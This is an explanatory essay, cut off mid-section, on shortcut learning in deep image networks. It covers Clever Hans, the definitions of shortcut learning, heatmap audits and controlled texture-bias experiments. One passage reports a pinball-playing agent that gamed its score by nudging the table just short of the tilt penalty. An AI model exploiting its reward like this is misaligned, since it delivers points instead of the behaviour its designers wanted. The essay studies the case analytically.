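# Are state-of-the-art deep neural networks immune to shortcut learning?

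## What shortcut learning is, and why deep networks were thought to avoid it

Shortcut learning is a failure in which a machine learning system relies on a cue that correlates with the right answer in its data but is not what the task is about. A program meant to recognise cows may learn to recognise grass instead, because most photographs of cows contain some, and its answers will be right as long as the cows stand on grass. The problem is older than today's AI, but deep neural networks, which underlie nearly all of today's AI, once had a reputation for avoiding it.

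The plainest statement of that reputation is in a joint press release from March 2019 by TU Berlin, the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (Fraunhofer HHI) and the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD). It announced a study that had found deep networks relying on traces of image preparation. SUTD's version, *How intelligent is artificial intelligence?* (2019), calls the networks "algorithms that were so far considered immune against such lapses". Fraunhofer HHI's translation, *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), says they "until now were considered immune to such lapses". Neither version names anyone who held this belief, and the claim does not appear in the results or discussion of the study itself, *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). To examine who held the belief and why,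 we first need to define some terms.

### Networks and training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. To classify an image, the network takes in the pixel values and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's output and applies a simple function to them. The final output is a score for each possible answer. A "deep" network has many layers.

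A deep network learns its decision rule from examples that people or an automatic process have labelled with the right answer, such as "cow" or "camel". A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the label, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. This cycle repeats many times, but nothing in it specifies why a picture deserves its label. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that a network trained to tell waterbirds from landbirds gets pictures and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird.

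Few networks are trained from scratch. Pretraining is a long first round of training on a large, broad collection of data. Fine-tuning is a shorter second round on data for the particular task, starting from the pretrained parameters. The image network in the 2019 study had gone through both. Pretraining is one of the things people have expected to protect a network from shortcut learning.

### The horse

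The study's title refers to Clever Hans, a Berlin horse who was famous around 1904 for tapping out the answers to sums, calendar questions and problems in musical harmony with his hoof. His owner, the mathematics teacher Wilhelm von Osten, sincerely believed in him. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then tested Hans under varied conditions. He reports in *Clever Hans* that the horse was right in 90 to 100% of trials when the questioner knew the answer, and in at most 10% when the questioner did not. With large blinders on, Hans got 89% of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he could not.

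The cue was a movement of the head. Questioners bent forward very slightly after asking a question. When Hans reached the right number of taps, they unknowingly jerked their heads up a little, and he stopped. People who learned to make this movement on purpose could make him tap any number they chose.

Counting Hans's correct answers to questions asked under the usual conditions could not have exposed this, because he got them right. A poor test could also miss it. The blinders von Osten first supplied were so small that Hans could perhaps see around them, so Pfungst had to class 39 of 108 trials as undecided. Hans answered correctly in 72% of those. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, would have concluded that Hans needed no visual signs. A Berlin newspaper reported that he still answered correctly in blinders.

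"Clever Hans behaviour" has since come to mean reaching the right answer through an unintended cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* equates it with relying on a shortcut.

### Four kinds of decision rule

The usual definitions of shortcut learning come from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of a star from pictures of a moon. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the arrangement changed, because it had learned to use the object's position and ignore its shape.

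Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network might learn by which data each rule works on. An uninformative rule fails even on the training data, and an overfitting rule works only on the training data. A shortcut also passes a same-distribution test, which uses held-out data from the same source as the training data, usually a random slice set aside beforehand. It fails a shifted test, in which the link between the cue and the label has changed or broken. Only the intended solution, which uses the intended feature (here the shape), works on the training data and passes both tests.

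| Kind of rule | Example with stars and moons | Training data | Same-distribution test | Shifted test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | "Star" whenever there is a white pixel | fails | fails | fails |
| Overfitting | Memorise each training picture | works | fails | fails |
| Shortcut | Go by location | works | works | fails |
| Intended | Go by shape | works | works | works |

The last column leaves another possible shortcut untested. Moons in these pictures are smaller than stars, so a network could also succeed by counting white pixels. Moving the shapes would not expose this rule, but changing their sizes would. Passing one shifted test therefore rules out only one shortcut, and someone has to think of the others. A network's design can also make it immune to a particular shortcut, though only to that one. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies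 the same small filters at every position in the image, could not have relied on location.

People decide what counts as "intended." *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* makes this explicit by formally defining a task as having a set of relevant input features. Any correlation between the target and a feature outside that set is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on such a correlation. If the task were to sort birds by habitat, the water behind the bird would be relevant and the bird's own features would be spurious cues.

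The survey also distinguishes two sources of spurious correlations. Some come from sampling, as when only the waterbird pictures happen to carry a photographer's signature. Others exist in the world, such as the correlation between waterbirds and water, since waterbirds spend more time near it. Careful data collection can remove the first kind but not the second, because a perfectly representative sample would still contain it.

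### What an average hides

A hypothetical collection of 1,000 photographs contains 475 cows on grass, 25 cows on sand, 475 camels on sand and 25 camels on grass. The rule "grass means cow, sand means camel" labels 950 of them correctly, an accuracy of 95%, but it mislabels every cow on sand and every camel on grass.

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the combination of label and incidental cue it handles worst, so the grass rule's is 0%. A second rule that uses the animal's shape and errs one time in ten in every group scores 90% both overall and on its worst group. Anyone choosing by average accuracy on a same-distribution test will pick the grass rule. If each kind of animal appeared equally often on both backgrounds, the grass rule's overall accuracy would drop to 50%, while the shape rule's would stay at 90%.

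In practice, test data often contain the same spurious correlations as the training data, as Delzer and Bender (2026) observe in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, so the high scores persist when developers choose a model. Worst-group accuracy would expose the problem, but somebody must already suspect the cue and record whether it appears in each picture. The groups that reveal the shortcut also tend to be tiny. With 25 pictures of cows on sand, classifying one more correctly raises the group's score by four percentage points, and Delzer and Bender found that having so few examples made the choice of model unreliable.

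### Grounds for the older belief

Before deep networks became standard, most image recognition systems used hand-built features. Engineers wrote formulas that summarised edges, gradients and textures, and a simple classifier learned to combine the results. Researchers could reasonably hope that features learned from a million labelled photographs would represent the objects themselves more closely.

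Early results encouraged the hope that deep networks would avoid shortcuts. In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) took a network trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photos, froze it, and used the activity of its late layers as features for other tasks. They asked whether such features could capture "real semantic information" and so undo the bias of a particular collection. In one test, a classifier trained only on digital SLR photos of office objects had to recognise the same kinds of object in webcam images. It was right 39% of the time with SURF, a standard hand-built feature, and 91% of the time with the learned features. They wrote that the learned features made the shift between the two cameras "largely non-existent".

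In the same table, a classifier trained on Amazon product photographs and tested on webcam pictures reached 52% accuracy with the learned features. That was far above the 11% for SURF, but training on a small number of webcam pictures gave 78%. The learned features removed the effect of changing cameras within an office, but a change in the kind of picture still lowered accuracy.

Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) stated this belief in close to its 2019 form in *Analyzing Classifiers*. They compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older method built on hand-made features, using heatmaps that show how much each part of an image contributed to the output. The older system had been recognising horses largely by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs. The deep network had not, and they concluded that deep networks base their decisions on "the actual object" and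 ignore its context. They argued that the network was accurate enough (a mean average precision of 72% against 60%) not to need context, and that learning many tasks at once favoured features composed from natural images over low-level ones such as copyright text.

The accuracy argument is weak. Bach and colleagues warn that the older system's scores may overstate its performance because the test images share the context of the training images, and the deep network was scored on the same test images. The heatmaps are better evidence, but they show only that the deep network generally used less context than the older system, in amounts that varied from class to class. Yet the paper's conclusion is that the network ignores context. "Aeroplane" was among the classes with the least use of context, but the 2019 study found a fine-tuned network relying on the padding at the border of aeroplane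 images.

Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek co-wrote both papers, so the researchers whose institutions announced in 2019 that the belief had been overturned were largely the same ones who had published it.

### How widely people held it

Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) also described this optimism in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias*. They wrote that previous work "seemed to imply" that learned features had solved, or would soon solve, the problem of moving between image collections, and *DeCAF* is among the works they cite. But they described the view in order to test it, and it held up poorly in their tests, which appeared seven months before *Analyzing Classifiers*.

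The study used twelve image collections. A classifier using learned features identified which collection a picture came from more accurately than one using hand-built features, so the richer learned features had also preserved more of each collection's quirks. Results for recognition across collections were mixed. A car detector trained on one laboratory collection scored about 94% average precision on a second collection, compared with about 25% for hand-built features. A cow detector trained on the same laboratory collection scored 92% on that collection but under 10% on each of the three others. The laboratory cows may simply have been too few and too alike, so this drop does not prove that the detector relied on a shortcut, but it does show that learned features had not solved the problem in general.

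In 2011, just before deep networks took off, Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained classifiers to play "Name That Dataset", and the classifiers guessed with high accuracy which collection a picture came from. Models trained on one collection also did well only on that collection, according to *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (Liu and He, 2024). Since the 2011 work used hand-built descriptors, a believer in deep learning could blame these results on the old methods.

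Later warnings left no such way out:

- In 2016 Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin showed a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. They had built it to fail, choosing the training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow, in order to see whether people would notice. It shows that the thing can happen, and nothing about how often it does.
- Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2017), in *Examining CNN Representations with respect to Dataset Bias*, warned that ordinary testing cannot reveal such flaws in a deep network, because the test images may share the bias.
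- In 2018 Sara Beery and colleagues reported that networks failed to recognise cows in unexpected places such as beaches, and John Zech and colleagues found a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify hospitals.
- Early in 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues described standard networks for language as "prone to adopting shallow heuristics", a passage that The Gradient's *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* quotes.

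"Considered immune" fits the optimism in some research between about 2013 and 2015, mostly about images, which some researchers had already tested and found unjustified. It did not describe the research literature as a whole by March 2019.

### The belief in its present form

The expectation has since moved from depth to scale. The usual version of ImageNet has over a million images. Among web collections, LAION has two billion image-text pairs and DataComp has one billion. The reasoning is that a model pretrained on that much of the web has presumably seen cows on beaches, and so has less reason to rely on grass. This is usually a hope and seldom an outright claim of immunity. Liu and He describe a decade of building datasets that were larger, more diverse and "hopefully less biased".

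If every group in the cow-and-camel example were a thousand times larger, the grass rule would still score 95%. But there would be 25,000 cows on sand instead of 25, which would give the network more counterexamples to learn from and make them harder to memorise one by one. Data from new sources may also contain the groups in different proportions, which would directly lower the rule's accuracy. Broad data can therefore be expected to help, though more because of its variety than its volume. Correlations that exist in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water, will appear in the data however much is collected.

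Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2020 that shortcut opportunities were "by no means disappearing" as datasets grew by orders of magnitude. Liu and He tested a related question by repeating the Name That Dataset experiment with modern collections. They trained a network to identify which of three collections an image came from, using a million images each from YFCC (photographs from Flickr), CC and DataComp (both from the wider web). The network was right on 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% for guessing, and a network with only 7,000 parameters still reached 72.4%. As a control, they split a single collection at random into pretend datasets. The network then found no pattern that carried over to new images, so its accuracy on the real collections reflects real differences between them.

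The network's task in this experiment was to find the signatures, so finding them was not a shortcut. A more relevant result is that a network pretrained on the pooled images without dataset names also encoded the differences between datasets, and a simple linear classifier using its features could identify the source 78% of the time. The largest collections therefore contain these cues, and networks detect them. Dataset classification cannot show whether a network uses the cues when it has a different task. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) still calls dataset bias a significant challenge.

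### Three questions in one word

Calling deep networks "immune" to shortcut learning conflates three claims that need different evidence. The first is that deep networks never learn shortcuts. One well-documented case refutes this, and the literature had several before the press release went out. The other two are that deep networks are less prone to shortcuts than older methods, and that large models are less prone than small ones. A single case can't refute either of these, so testing them requires comparisons.

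It is much harder to say how common shortcuts are. Examples are published because they are striking, so even a large number of them can't be used to estimate a rate. That would require testing many models in the same way and reporting those that passed as well as those that failed. Müller's remark in the 2019 release that perhaps half of the AI systems in use rely on such strategies is a guess at this rate.

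How much harm a shortcut does depends on whether the cue still predicts the label where the network is used, and on how serious a mistake would be there. On a farm where every cow stands on grass and there are no camels, a network that uses grass to tell cows from camels will work without error for years.

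## Heatmap audits: what trained networks were found to look at

In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues reported shortcut learning in supposedly immune networks. They computed heatmaps of trained models' decisions and looked for decisions that relied on the wrong part of the picture. An audit like this can refute the claim that deep networks never learn shortcuts, and it can compare two models if both are tested on the same pictures. It is much worse at showing that a model has not learned shortcuts, as later audits with related tools demonstrated.

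### From a score to a heatmap

The heatmaps came from a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from a model's score for one answer, say "horse", and divides that score among the pixels. The shares have to add up to the whole. If $f(x)$ is the score for image $x$ and $R_p$ is the relevance of pixel $p$, then

$$\sum_p R_p = f(x)$$

The division runs backwards through the layers. Each neuron (a unit that computes one of a layer's weighted sums) hands its relevance down to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. Write $z_{ij}$ for the contribution of neuron $i$ to neuron $j$ in the layer above, which is usually the activity of $i$ times the weight of the connection. Neuron $i$ then receives

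$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j$$

If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and the two neurons below it contributed 3 and 1 to its sum, they receive 6 and 2. A neuron that fed several others adds up the shares it receives from them, and the procedure repeats until it reaches the pixels.

Contributions can also be negative. When positive and negative ones nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the shares become very large, so practitioners modify the formula, often using different rules for different layers. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) describes current tools for this method and stresses that good results depend on matching the rules to the model. A heatmap therefore depends on the analyst's choices as well as on the model and the picture.

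One heatmap explains one decision, and Lapuschkin and colleagues were working with PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. To avoid reading thousands of heatmaps one at a time, they developed spectral relevance analysis, which sorts them into groups:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to a common size, here a grid of 20 by 20 cells. (Grids from 5 by 5 to 50 by 50 gave much the same results.)
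3. Link each heatmap to the few others most similar to it, and look for clusters with many links inside them and few between them.
4. Estimate the number of clusters from the eigengap, and look at typical members of each.

Let $W$ be the matrix with a 1 for every linked pair of heatmaps and a 0 elsewhere, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of each heatmap's number of links. The matrix $L = D - W$ has one zero eigenvalue for every completely separate cluster. Real clusters usually have some links between them, so the corresponding eigenvalues are only close to zero. The jump from these to the larger eigenvalues is called the eigengap. If it comes after the fourth eigenvalue, the model probably has about four distinct ways of arriving at the answer.

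Clustering the heatmaps rather than the photographs matters. When Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered the horse photographs, they got one connected mass arranged by scene and colour, whereas the heatmaps of a model with a shortcut fell into separate clusters.

### Horses, boats and a source tag

The study re-examined the two models from *Analyzing Classifiers*, the Fisher vector classifier and the deep network that was pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on PASCAL VOC pictures. The scores below are average precision, which measures how well a model ranks pictures that contain the object above pictures that don't.

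| Class | Fisher vector | Deep network | What the Fisher vector classifier used | What the network used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.5% | 81.6% | Source tag, hurdles, sometimes horse and rider | Horse and rider |
| Boat | 70.9% | 77.2% | Water in the lower part of the picture | Outline of the boat |
| Aeroplane | 79.1% | 88.1% | The plane, and sky near the top | The plane, and in some pictures the padded border |
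| Mean of 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% | | |

The two models recognized horses almost equally well, but in different ways. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag from the same online image archive in or near the bottom left corner. Clustering the Fisher vector heatmaps gave four groups: horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and showjumping hurdles.

Because heatmaps alone would have left some doubt about this, Lapuschkin and colleagues also edited the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the older Fisher vector classifier no longer found a horse, and when they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, it detected a horse. Removing the tag left the network's answer and heatmap almost unchanged. Shown a shipwreck on dry land, the Fisher vector classifier answered "aeroplane", while the network still found evidence for a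 boat in the wreck's outline.

Comparing the two models' scores class by class would not have led anyone to the tag, because the scores differed most on classes such as birds, dogs and sheep, and the horse scores looked unremarkable.

### The padding nobody had noticed

The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers shrank each photograph until its longer side measured 256 pixels and filled the remaining strips of the square by repeating the pixels at the photograph's edge. Photographs of planes in flight usually have plain sky at the edges, so the filled strips came out smooth and blue.

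The cluster analysis flagged "aeroplane" because the network's heatmaps for that class split unusually clearly. One small cluster had its relevance along the top and bottom borders of the image, where the network had learned to treat smooth strips as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had missed this when they went through heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. Their overall measure of context did not reveal it either. This measure is the average relevance outside the box around the object divided by the average inside it, and it was low for aeroplanes.

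Nobody could have found this cue by cleaning the photographs, because it was not in them. The researchers' own preparation had added it.

To check the finding, they made the pictures square in six ways and compared the network's average "aeroplane" score:

- repeating the edge pixels, as before
- mirroring the picture's content outwards
- cropping the picture to its central square, with no filling at all
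- filling with sky blue
- filling with one random colour
- filling with random noise

On aeroplane pictures, every alternative gave a lower average score than repeating the edge. Noise lowered it most, a uniform random colour less, and sky blue much less still. That ordering is consistent with a network that treats a smooth border, especially a blue one, as evidence of an aeroplane. On pictures without aeroplanes, blue strips raised the "aeroplane" score, and did so more at the top and bottom than at the sides, which makes sense for a rule learned from pictures taken with the camera pointed upwards. Lapuschkin and colleagues expect that such a network, attached to a camera pointed at the sky, might report many aeroplanes that aren't there.

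According to the paper, the network "does not dominantly depend" on the border to recognise aeroplanes. The tests support this, but they measured changes in the score rather than how many aeroplanes the network missed as a result, so the effect on its error rate is unknown. The network relied mostly on the plane and gained some confidence from the border, whereas the Fisher vector classifier stopped recognising the horse when the tag was removed.

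In this study, then, the network relied on unintended cues less than the older classifier did, but it was not immune to them. An appendix says that the network "shows none of these shortcomings", meaning the reliance on the tag and on water, some pages before it describes the padding.

The comparison is weaker evidence about depth itself, because the two classifiers differed in other ways. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, which has many animal categories (among them "zebra" and "sorrel", a kind of horse), and the Fisher vector classifier was not. The network was then trained on the 2012 edition of PASCAL VOC, and the older classifier on the 2007 edition. The Fisher vector classifier also divides each picture into fixed regions, which makes it easy to exploit a cue that always appears in one corner. Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's pretraining and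 to the older classifier's fixed regions and small, uniform training set. The result therefore favours a pretrained deep network over an older system trained on little data, but doesn't show which difference was responsible. There is also a hint that neural networks can use the horse tag. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), which presents heatmaps with a measure of their certainty, used the same 2007 photographs and found the tag relevant to "horse" with high certainty.

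The network was also no longer state of the art, since it was a variant of AlexNet, a design from 2012. Results from it could refute a claim about all deep networks but were weak evidence about the best ones of 2019.

### A pinball player that ignores the flippers

The study's other well-known example is a network that learned to play the Atari game *Video Pinball* by trial and error, with the score as its reward. Its heatmaps gave the flippers no relevance. The network steered the ball by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the tilt penalty. It sent the ball through one target four times to earn an extra ball, then moved it to another target and passed it back and forth there for points.

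The pinball player's nudging works by a different mechanism from shortcut learning, though people often classify it that way. A source tag only accompanies horses, so a rule based on the tag fails when one appears without the other. Nudging produces points in every game with those rules, but the score rewarded a kind of play its designers did not have in mind. Collecting more varied games would not change the network's behaviour, whereas a stricter tilt rule would. The pinball player is therefore not evidence about whether networks are immune to misleading cues.

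### The same method on ImageNet and on skin

PASCAL VOC is small, which could explain the aeroplane result. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, applied the method to ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, and to VGG-16, a widely used network. Comparing a thousand sets of eigenvalues by eye is impractical, so they added a score for how cleanly each class's heatmaps separate into clusters and ranked the classes by it.

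Some of the clusters near the top were odd. For "stole", the garment, some heatmaps centred on the heads of shop mannequins. "Carton" images had Chinese characters across the middle, "mountain bike" images had a grey border with a watermark, and "garbage truck" images had a watermark in the bottom left corner. One "laptop" cluster showed essentially the same computer-drawn lid with different patterns on it.

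Anders and colleagues then pasted several of these candidates into every test picture to see how much accuracy fell. The results varied widely. Retraining the network to ignore the characters on cartons clearly improved its accuracy on pictures containing them, so the original network had been using them. The garbage-truck watermark stood out in the heatmaps but made hardly any difference to accuracy, a result they called "somewhat surprising". Heatmaps can therefore suggest which features to test, but a feature that stands out may have little effect on accuracy.

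The largest effect came from the outlines of jigsaw pieces, which made an ordinarily trained network's accuracy collapse when they were laid over every picture. But it's debatable whether this is a shortcut, because a picture covered in jigsaw outlines looks like a jigsaw puzzle. The paper concedes that for many pictures in the class, the outlines are the only thing that defines it. Clustering can't determine whether the outlines are an intended feature.

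ISIC 2019 is a public collection of skin lesion photographs in which coloured plasters appear beside the lesion in only one class, harmless moles. Researchers already knew about the plasters, and Anders and colleagues tested whether a VGG-16 network with 82% accuracy on held-out pictures relied on them. They found the direction in the network's internal activity that distinguished pictures with plasters from those without, then shifted the activity for every picture toward that of the plaster pictures. At the deepest of the three layers they tried, the average probability given to the correct diagnosis fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and the probability of "harmless mole" rose from 0.51 to 0.94.

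The experiment altered the network's internal activity, not the photographs, and the change may have been larger than any a real plaster would cause. It therefore doesn't quite show that a plaster next to a melanoma would make the network classify the cancer as harmless. Heatmaps of the extracted direction centred on the plasters, so the researchers had probably isolated the right feature. They could also cancel the effect by holding the activity along that direction at a fixed value, which returned the probabilities almost exactly to where they had started. That is not very surprising, since they were removing what they had added. The paper acknowledges that its method suppresses a cue without teaching the network to use better ones.

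### Bird feeders without birds

A more direct test is to find real photographs that contain the cue but not the object. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues did this for ImageNet on a large scale in *Spurious Features Everywhere*. They call a spurious feature harmful if it alone can make a classifier predict the class. A feeder can reasonably raise a classifier's confidence when a hummingbird is also in the photo, since people use context too, but predicting "hummingbird" from the feeder alone is a mistake.

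Their search used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, rather than relevance propagation. For each class, they applied it to the activity of a network's last hidden layer on the training pictures, with each unit weighted by how much it counts towards that class. For each direction, they also generated an artificial image that maximised it, starting from plain grey. If the image for a "hummingbird" direction showed a feeder and no bird, the direction was suspect. Generating these images requires a network trained to resist tiny malicious changes to its input, because an ordinary network yields meaningless noise.

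For each of the 1,000 classes, a researcher looked at ten directions, using example pictures and heatmaps. This took about 45 seconds per class and 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the researcher's list of spurious features, it contained 322 features in 230 classes.

Neuhaus and colleagues confirmed that classifiers could respond to these cues without the object, using pictures from OpenImages, a separate collection of nine million photographs, with additions from Flickr. They found pictures of feeders without hummingbirds, graffiti without freight cars, eucalyptus without koalas and jets of water without fireboats that four different classifiers all labelled as the missing object. Some of the feeders had bees on them, and the classifiers still chose "hummingbird" even though "bee" is also an ImageNet class. A feeder was fully visible in only about 15% of the hummingbird training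 pictures and partly visible in another 15%, so networks can learn a cue that is absent from most of a class's training pictures.

Neuhaus and colleagues applied one procedure to every class, so their result helps estimate how common spurious features are, which collections of striking examples cannot do. But the figure of 23% of classes depends on that procedure. An earlier search by another group, with looser criteria and a different network, reported 630 spurious features in 357 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues inspected only ten directions per class, so their count may be too low.

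To compare other models, they then built a test set of 75 pictures for each of 100 features. The measure is the chance that a model gives a higher "hummingbird" score to a random picture of a hummingbird than to a random picture of a feeder without one, averaged over the 100 features. A model that ignores the cues would score 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes only | Pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k first |
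|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |

Broader pretraining reduced shortcut learning in both models but did not eliminate it. Part of the gain arose because ImageNet-21k has separate classes for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network pretrained on it has had to learn to recognize each as a distinct object. Models pretrained on far larger web collections did no better, with scores of 0.879 and 0.912 for two trained on two billion image-text pairs.

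These numbers don't measure error rates in ordinary use, because a picture entered the test set only if at least two of four chosen classifiers had already misclassified it. The set may be particularly hard for models that resemble those four.

### Pretraining without labels

Much of today's pretraining uses no class labels, and one might hope this removes a network's reason to link a source tag to the label "horse". Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, tested several models trained this way. Because there was no label to explain, they explained why a model represents two pictures as similar. Their version of relevance propagation shows which pairs of regions, one from each picture, account for the similarity.

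Their medical example imitates the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, when scans of patients were scarce. They combined 2,597 chest X-rays without Covid from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 535 scans, some with Covid and some without, from a collection on GitHub. They used PubMedCLIP, a model pretrained on medical images, to turn the scans into features, then trained a simple classifier to detect Covid from those features. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%.

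That figure combines very different results from two sources. The classifier got every NIH scan right, which a model could do just by recognising where a scan came from. On the GitHub scans its accuracy was 75.2%, and it flagged 40% of the Covid-free ones as Covid. The similarity heatmaps suggest a cause for these errors. In the example pairs, PubMedCLIP represented two Covid scans as alike because both had writing on them, and Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the classifier inherited this reliance on writing. This is plausible, but they built a dataset in which source and diagnosis were closely linked, so the study shows how pretraining can carry a shortcut into a diagnostic tool but doesn't show how often that happens.

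The tests on general-purpose models are easier to interpret. CLIP, which learns by matching images to their captions, also gave weight to writing. Its accuracy at telling eight kinds of truck apart fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers added a logo to every picture. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by recognising two crops of the same photograph, responded to people in the pictures but not to the logo. Accuracy on sixteen kinds of fish, often photographed in the hands of the person who caught them, fell from 82.2% to 78.6% for SimCLR and from 83.1% to 75.6% for Barlow Twins when every picture contained a person and the classes were balanced. The accuracy of a comparison network trained with labels generally changed less.

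These losses are moderate, and most answers stayed correct, but each training method had its own weakness. Text in a picture often helps match it to its caption, and a person in the middle of a photograph stays in most crops. The bias came partly from the pretraining task, so adding more pictures of the same sort might not remove it.

Factory inspection gave a bigger drop, but in a detector that simply measures distances between pixels and isn't a deep network. Kauffmann and colleagues gave it pictures of flawless manufactured goods to learn from, and it flagged new pictures that differed too much from them. When they replaced the routine that shrinks the pictures with a better one, which smooths away fine grain, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, because it had been relying partly on the grain. PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector that does use a deep network,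 also got noticeably worse, and the paper describes it as "not fully immune". *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had reached a similar result by comparing heatmaps with hand-drawn outlines of the true defects. Every detector it examined gave some right answers for wrong reasons. The reasons differed between detectors, and combining several detectors reduced the problem.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

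All these audits depend on a person looking at a heatmap and noticing that something is wrong. That works for a watermark, but much less well when the cue is something no person would think of or has no particular place in the picture. Julius Adebayo and colleagues raised this objection in the title of a 2022 paper, "Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation". Neuhaus and colleagues describe that paper and an earlier one by the same group as showing "mixed success" for explanation methods used this way.

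The factory detector's ordinary heatmaps looked fairly good, with most of the relevance on the actual defect and some scattered over the background. Its reliance on grain showed up only when Kauffmann and colleagues broke the explanation down by fineness of detail as well as by position. Someone who checked only whether the bright area covered the defect might well have approved the detector.

Defenders of heatmap audits can reasonably reply that an analyst doesn't need to guess a shortcut in advance if it produces a recurring pattern in the heatmaps. The aeroplane case supports them. Nobody suspected the padding, and people had already looked through the heatmaps without noticing it. Clustering revealed it because the same odd pattern appeared across many pictures, and changing the padding then confirmed the shortcut without relying on anyone's reading of a heatmap.

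Some learned shortcuts don't produce a high clustering score. Anders and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with a cue they planted themselves. They made ten versions of the data, colouring 20% of the examples of one digit in each. They trained a network on each version and then coloured every test picture to see whether colour alone would mislead it. In most cases where the network had learned the colour, the clustering score was high. For the digit 8 it was close to zero, even though the network frequently mistook other coloured digits for an 8. For the digit 1 the score was high, but the network was comparatively hard to mislead.

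Shortcuts are hard to detect partly because they appear alongside the object itself. In another experiment, Anders and colleagues put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures in a training set, then looked for the marked pictures with a method that searches a network's internal activity for outliers. It did no better than chance. The same method was perfect at finding pictures of other objects that carried the patch and a false "aeroplane" label, as in a deliberate attack. Those pictures stand out because only the patch connects them to their label, whereas the marked aeroplane pictures also contain genuine aeroplane features that the network can use to classify them.

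The clustering score is most useful for deciding which classes to inspect first. When Anders and colleagues checked ImageNet classes by hand, a high score was a strong sign of a shortcut, but they also found likely shortcuts among the 20 classes with the lowest scores.

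## Controlled experiments: setting the intended feature against another cue

Heatmap audits depend on someone noticing an odd cue. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose the cue in advance and control how it relates to the right answer, so they can measure its effect without interpreting a heatmap. Some experiments show a trained network images in which two cues point to different answers. Others train a network on data in which the cue agrees with the label at a set rate, then count its errors on examples where the two disagree.

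### A cat with elephant skin

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) ran the best-known conflict test, in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They suspected that convolutional networks relied mostly on texture, meaning surface patterns such as fur or skin. This contradicted a popular account in which early layers detect edges and later layers assemble them into the shapes of objects.

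They first tried silhouettes and line drawings, which networks recognised much less well than people did. But such images look nothing like photographs, so the networks could have failed because the images were unfamiliar. The researchers therefore turned to style transfer, which repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. From 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures, they made 1,280 images in 16 categories, such as a cat with elephant skin. All four networks had recognised all the original objects and textures, so a network that answered "elephant" could recognise the cat in the original picture.

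People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then clicked on one of 16 icons. The instructions were neutral between shape and texture. If $n_s$ is the number of answers that match the shape and $n_t$ the number that match the texture, the share of shape decisions is

$$\frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

For people it was 95.9%. For the networks it was 42.9% (AlexNet), 31.2% (GoogLeNet), 22.1% (ResNet-50) and 17.2% (VGG-16).

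This share excludes the many answers that matched neither cue. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, ran a ResNet-50 on essentially the same images. The network gave the shape's label for 11.7% of them, the texture's label for 48.4%, and some other label for the remaining 40%.

It's debatable whether texture is a shortcut, because an elephant's skin is part of the elephant, unlike a source tag on a photograph of a horse. A network that identifies elephants by their skin will be right about nearly all photographs of elephants and wrong about a stone statue of one, so whether texture counts as a shortcut depends on whether the task includes statues. The experiment does show that networks and people with similar scores on ordinary photographs can use different rules.

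### What moves the preference

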